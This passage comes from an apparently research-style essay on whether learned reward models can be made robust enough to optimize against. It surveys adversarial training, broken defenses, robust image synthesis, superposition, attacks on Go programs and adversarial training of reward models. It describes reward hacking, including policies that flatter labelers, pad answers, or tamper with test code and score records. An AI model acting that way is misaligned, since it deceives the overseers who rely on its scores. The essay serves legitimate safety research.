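Length is the best-documented of these faults. Gao and colleagues mentioned other experiments in which optimized models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Training presumably exploited some other feature that the correction did not cover.

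A policy can learn to flatter even when the reward model makes no error. If the people who compare answers slightly prefer the ones that agree with them, a reward model that scores agreement highly is predicting its labels correctly, and a policy that learns to flatter is exploiting the labelers. The Pong agent that dropped the ball to please its human judges exploited them in much the same way. A perfectly robust reward model would not prevent this, and neither would a gold model that had learned from the same people. Agents that tamper with test code or with the system that records their score also exploit something other than a learned model's errors.

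The nonsense exploits most closely resemble adversarial examples, but they are also the easiest to catch. Zhao and colleagues could detect the problem from answer length alone. An answer that is only a little too long, too agreeable or too confident can pass the same check, and a human reviewer may well approve it.

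## Whether a learned evaluator can be made safe to optimize against

If ordinary training can find a reward model's errors, developers need a model with fewer errors, or with errors that are harder to find. The early safety argument gave little reason to expect one, because researchers could construct adversarial examples for every learned model they had tested. Those results don't rule out a better model, and researchers have been trying to build one ever since. They have made the most progress on image classifiers, whose answers people can easily check.

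### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training, the most successful defense, trains a model on inputs found by attacking it. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this with their one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single optimization problem:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss of a classifier with weights θ on a picture x with the correct label y. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of allowed changes, such as those that move no pixel value by more than ε. E is the average over all pictures. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer part finds the weights that give the lowest average loss under those changes. Without δ, the formula describes ordinary training.

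If training gets this worst-case loss close to zero, almost no allowed change can fool the classifier, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random allowed change and repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss. If a step leaves the allowed set, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside. The network then trains on the altered picture with the original label.

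This defense is only as good as PGD, so Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD was missing much worse changes. They restarted it 100,000 times around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but with similar losses and no extreme outliers. They concluded that other attacks using the gradient were unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, much worse changes might still exist.

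On MNIST, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of the full range, their best network classified 89% of the digits correctly under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 on the 255-point scale, the figure was 46%. The networks had to be considerably larger than ordinary classifiers because they had to classify every permitted alteration of each picture correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, a talk about this work, Mądry concluded that truly robust machine learning "might be possible after all", but said that CIFAR-10 still needed more work.

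### What became of the defenses of 2017

Thermometer encoding, one of the two defenses Goodfellow presented in December 2017, did not hold up. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so an attacker can't follow the gradient through it, and its inventors had to design a special attack to test it. On CIFAR-10, they reported 50% accuracy under attack with the encoding alone and 80% when they added adversarial training.

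Two months after the talk, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that the inventors' attack had been too weak. Its own attack ran the network as usual but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone. With adversarial training it fell to 30%, below the 47% measured for Mądry and colleagues' network, which had no encoding. The encoded network had trained only against the weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

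In the inventors' own tests, adversarial examples computed on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack reduced it only to 80%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it.

Many other defenses had the same weakness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference that were claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients being missing or misleading. They defeated six of these completely and one partially, but could not reduce the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed. They left out ensemble adversarial training, the other defense in Goodfellow's talk, because it was claimed to resist only attackers without access to the network.

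By June 2018, Goodfellow was calling it "extremely difficult" to defend a model when the attacker can adapt to the finished defense.

The failed defenses also show how easily a weak test can make an evaluator look robust. If an adversary fails to exploit a reward model, the model may be robust or the adversary may be bad at searching. Some of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed could help distinguish the two. For instance, random sampling shouldn't find errors that a directed attack missed. If best-of-n selection exploits a reward model that a specially trained adversary could not, developers should not treat the adversary's failure as evidence of robustness.

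### How robust image classifiers have become

Progress since then has been slow. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks, again with changes of up to 8 on the 255-point scale. The best ordinary classifiers were close to 100% on unaltered pictures. Bartoldson's team estimated that, with further scaling, accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%. Human accuracy on the altered pictures also leveled off near 90%, because some of them no longer clearly showed the original object, so part of the remaining gap comes from the pictures rather than from flaws in the classifiers.

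*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* reports a larger gap on ImageNet, based on 2022 figures. The best undefended classifier scored 91% on unaltered pictures. A defense called DiffPure scored 74% on unaltered pictures and 43% on pictures whose pixel values were changed by up to 4 on the 255-point scale. The essay also cites evidence that training against one type of change can make a model weaker against another.

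These tests measure only resistance to small changes, which Goodfellow had conceded were not the real problem for alignment.

### Pictures from a robust classifier

An experiment in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) comes much closer to what the safety argument is about. It used gradient ascent on a classifier's score to make pictures, which is the same calculation as in the universal engineering machine. This method had previously tended to produce colored static, but with an adversarially trained classifier it produced recognizable pictures of dogs, birds and buildings.

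For each class, the researchers averaged the training photographs and measured how the pixels varied together. From these statistics they drew a random starting picture, which looked like a colored blur. They then adjusted the picture along the gradient to raise its score for the class, staying within a fixed distance of the blur. The same classifier could also fill in missing parts of photographs and turn rough sketches into realistic animals. The classifier for the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, so a less accurate evaluator was much safer to optimize against than a more accurate one.

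This is a counterexample to the claim that optimizing a learned model's score must produce nonsense. It also shows that a defense against tiny changes can carry over to larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues' results for digits with lines across them gave little reason to expect that.

However, the search started from a blur that already had the typical colors of its class, and it could not go far from there. The evolutionary search that produced the fooling images had no such limit. The classifier's task of recognizing, say, a dog was also easier than a reward model's task of judging which of two good answers is better, and a search against a reward model will push toward whatever it scores highest.

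Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures beat those of BigGAN, a leading image generator, on one measure of quality but did much worse on another. The Inception Score uses another network to check whether pictures are varied and easy to classify. Their pictures scored 259, and BigGAN's scored 233. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. Their pictures scored 36.0, and BigGAN's scored 7.4. The researchers explained that their pictures were essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks, so the network behind the Inception Score was probably overconfident about them. Even this successful optimization therefore seems to have inflated a learned measure that it never used.

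Robustness also didn't guarantee that a classifier had learned the right thing. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras, and in one version of the training it learned to rely partly on the background. Maximizing its zebra score would then change the background, much as a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach would waste bleach.

Later work combined a robust classifier with a diffusion model, which learns what pictures normally look like and generates them by gradually removing noise. A classifier's gradient can steer this process toward a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better pictures with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one. The diffusion model acts much like the KL penalty for language models, since it keeps the search near familiar outputs. In this experiment, improving the evaluator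 still helped when the search was already restricted.

### Ironing out the squiggles

Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo tested how closely robust networks agree with people. They attacked the networks with image changes of up to 30, on a scale where two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The altered pictures also changed which animal people saw, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect.

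A 2024 online essay used these results to revisit Yudkowsky's prediction about "weird squiggles". It argued that the results suggest Christiano may have been right that adversarial training can remove such errors, given enough data and a large enough model, but it did not claim that anyone had solved the problem.

A reply to the essay explained why success with pictures might not transfer to alignment. Adversarial training requires a set of allowed changes and the correct label for every altered input. With photographs, both are easy to specify, because a picture that differs only slightly from a photograph of a bird still shows a bird. But a highly capable AI system could do almost anything, so the set of allowed changes would have to include nearly every possible behavior. Developers could not copy labels from nearby examples, so they would have to ask people to judge each behavior. This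 would be slow, and people might be fooled too.

This objection concerns the data rather than the networks, and it is more persuasive than the claim that networks can never be robust. It is weaker for tasks where people can easily check results, and for agents that can't move far from behavior people have already judged.

### Errors that come from the data

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and the answer affects whether anyone can remove them from a reward model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many come from patterns that help predict the label, but that people don't notice and an attacker can easily reverse.

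"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f of the input. For two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

A hypothetical classifier shows why training would favor such features. Suppose a picture's overall shape gives the right label 90% of the time, and an attacker can't change the shape. The picture also contains 1,000 faint hints, each equal to 0.1 · y plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, where y is the correct label.

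- Any one hint is nearly useless, but the average of all 1,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will rely on the hints because they are more accurate than the shape.
- An attacker who moves each hint by 0.2 in the wrong direction, a fifth of its natural variation, turns the average from 0.1 · y into −0.1 · y. The hints are then wrong 99.9% of the time.

A classifier that used only the shape would withstand the attack but lose almost ten percentage points of ordinary accuracy. On this account, robust classifiers are often less accurate because they ignore real evidence.

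Ilyas and colleagues tested their account by training on pictures that seemed to have the wrong labels. The procedure ran as follows:

1. Take a training picture, such as one of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Use a standard network to find a tiny change that makes the network classify the dog as a cat.
3. Put the altered picture into a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, it is simply a mislabeled dog.
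4. Train a new network on the new set, then test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

The new network classified ordinary photographs well, although its training data contained no correctly labeled cats. It must have learned from the tiny changes, which must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the original network, the new one would have learned nothing useful about photographs.

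In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to construct training pictures containing mainly the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on these pictures, without any attacks, produced a fairly robust classifier. This is strong evidence that the data contributes to adversarial vulnerability, but it doesn't show that the data is the only cause. They noted that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that did not use non-robust features.

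Answer length is plausibly a non-robust feature in reward models, since it predicts approval but a policy can easily make answers longer without making them better. More comparisons of the same kind would only strengthen the learned association between length and approval. Other reward models trained on similar comparisons would probably learn the same association, so averaging their scores wouldn't help much. Developers would need comparisons in which long answers are worse, or a training method that keeps length from affecting the score.

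### Errors that come from compression

Two studies from 2025 traced adversarial examples to how networks store what they have learned. A network represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in a space of internal values. In a space with 500 dimensions, at most 500 directions can be at right angles to one another. Networks often represent more features than that by letting directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates others.

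Few features are active in an ordinary picture, so the interference stays small. An attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "wheel" by 0.1, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.1. Each adds only 0.01 to the network's reading of "wheel", but together they add 1, as much as a real wheel might. These small activations add up inside the network just as tiny pixel changes do in a linear model.

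In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether overlap between features makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using small networks where they could control the overlap. When a network had enough dimensions for every class, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When they forced classes to share dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the changes to the inputs closely matched those they had calculated from the overlaps.

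The overlaps could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Separately trained networks arranged the features differently when those features were unrelated in the training data, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features tended to occur together in a strict pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Evidence from realistic networks is weaker. In image classifiers that had to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes in only two dimensions, the overlaps predicted much of an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

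In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) made the stronger claim that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks, they found that more superposition made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They also found indirect signs that robust versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, had less superposition. But they had no way to directly change superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust.

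If Gorton and Lewis are right, robustness unavoidably involves a tradeoff. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, so a reward model made robust by reducing it would have to be larger or represent fewer features. Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies withstood more optimization fits this account, but also fits others. Gorton and Lewis also offered their own explanation of the relabeling experiment. In their view, a new network can learn from attacks because they activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful for real pictures.

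There is evidence for a third cause as well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from what it calls adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. If the three accounts also apply to reward models, they have different practical implications:

| Cause of the error | Likely exploit | Would other reward models share it? | What might help |
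|---|---|---|---|
| A real but easily faked pattern in the data | Padding, a confident tone | Yes, if they learned from similar comparisons | Comparisons that break the pattern |
| Overlapping features | Unusual combinations that ordinary answers don't contain | Often, if similar data leads to similar overlaps | Larger models, or fewer features |
| A quirk of one set of weights | Almost anything | Rarely | Several models, or retraining |

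Most exploits that researchers have found in language-model training look like the first kind. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with better networks alone, but it also makes the exploits easier to understand and describe.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar designs

Adversarial training for classifiers relies on knowing the correct label of an altered picture. An engineer who searches for a fast car has no such label for a strange new design without building it. In 2021, Brandon Trabucco and colleagues got around this with conservative objective models, which assume that designs found by attacking the model are worse than they look. The model f predicts the value of a design, and training minimizes

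½ · E[(f(x) − y)²] + α · (E[f(x′)] − E[f(x)])

Here x is a design from the data and y is its measured value, so the first part is ordinary prediction error. Each x′ is a design reached by starting at a known design and following the gradient of f toward higher predictions. The second part lowers the predictions for these designs relative to the known ones, and α sets how strongly.

With the speed predictor that expected an absurd speed from a 10,000-horsepower engine, the search during training would move toward bigger engines, and the penalty would lower their predicted speeds until they no longer looked so attractive. This doesn't require anyone to know how fast such a car would really go. But the penalty also falls on unusual designs that really are better, so too large a penalty would prevent the engineer from discovering anything.

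Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on problems including the design of protein sequences, robot bodies and superconducting materials, and it did better than many existing methods. Later methods reported better average results on the same problems, including some that generate designs with a diffusion model instead of optimizing a predictor's score. The universal engineering machine therefore now has some successes. For some of these problems, though, another learned model judged the final designs, so a design that exploited errors shared by both models could have been counted as an improvement, as could also have happened with Gao and colleagues' gold model.

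The method is also the closest practical equivalent of the cautious reward model that Aouad and colleagues assumed in their proof. But it is cautious mainly in the regions its search reaches during training, so a policy that searches longer or starts elsewhere could still reach an answer whose score training did not lower.

### New attacks on hardened Go programs

Go is a good test of whether defenses carry over to new attacks. The rules decide who won, so every game the defender trains on has a correct label. After Gleave's group beat KataGo, they studied attempts to fix it. Most of their successful attacks were "cyclic". The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo keeps evaluating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

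In 2024, Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had trained the program on hand-made positions showing the cyclic attack. For the second, the researchers repeatedly trained an adversary against KataGo and then trained KataGo against that adversary. For the third, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's network design, in case that design caused the weakness.

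Some of these defenses worked against known attacks, but a newly trained adversary won a large majority of its games against each defended program. Most of the new attacks were also cyclic. KataGo had learned to handle the examples it had seen but not variations on them, which a person who understands the trick can easily recognize.

The results weaken the hope that more capable systems will become robust on their own. They also weaken the claim, made in reply to the 2024 essay, that the lack of reliable labels was to blame, since labels were perfect here and the defenses still failed. But hardening did make attacks harder, since an adversary starting from random weights needed about twenty times as much training to win decisively. Such an increase might be enough to protect an evaluator if the optimization stops before it reaches the next exploit.

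### Reward models trained against attacks

In an early attempt at adversarial training for language, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) measured how long people took to find a classifier's mistakes. They trained the classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and paid people to find harmful ones that it accepted. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to find one, from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested changes and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, and did not reduce the classifier's performance on ordinary text. But half an hour of one person's time is very little search compared with a reinforcement learning run that scores millions of answers.

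In 2025, Alexander Bukharin and colleagues automated the search for errors in reward models. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. They added these to the training data as bad answers and retrained the reward model. Policies trained on the new reward model were more stable and produced better results than those trained on an ordinary one.

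This is better than waiting for exploits to appear, because it finds some of them before a policy does, and it doesn't require people to judge every strange answer. However, because the search uses disagreement in place of human labels, it can find only errors that the two models don't share. If many errors come from easily faked patterns in the comparisons, as Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests, both models may have learned those patterns, and the search would then miss the exploits that rely on them.

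Similarly, the retrained judge that learned to reject Zhao and colleagues' empty answers shows only that developers can remove an exploit once they know about it, as happened with the first attacks on KataGo. A stronger test would be to freeze the retrained judge, train a fresh policy against it for much longer than before, and have people check the highest-scoring answers. If exploits still appeared, developers could use the amount of training needed to find them to work out how far they could safely optimize.
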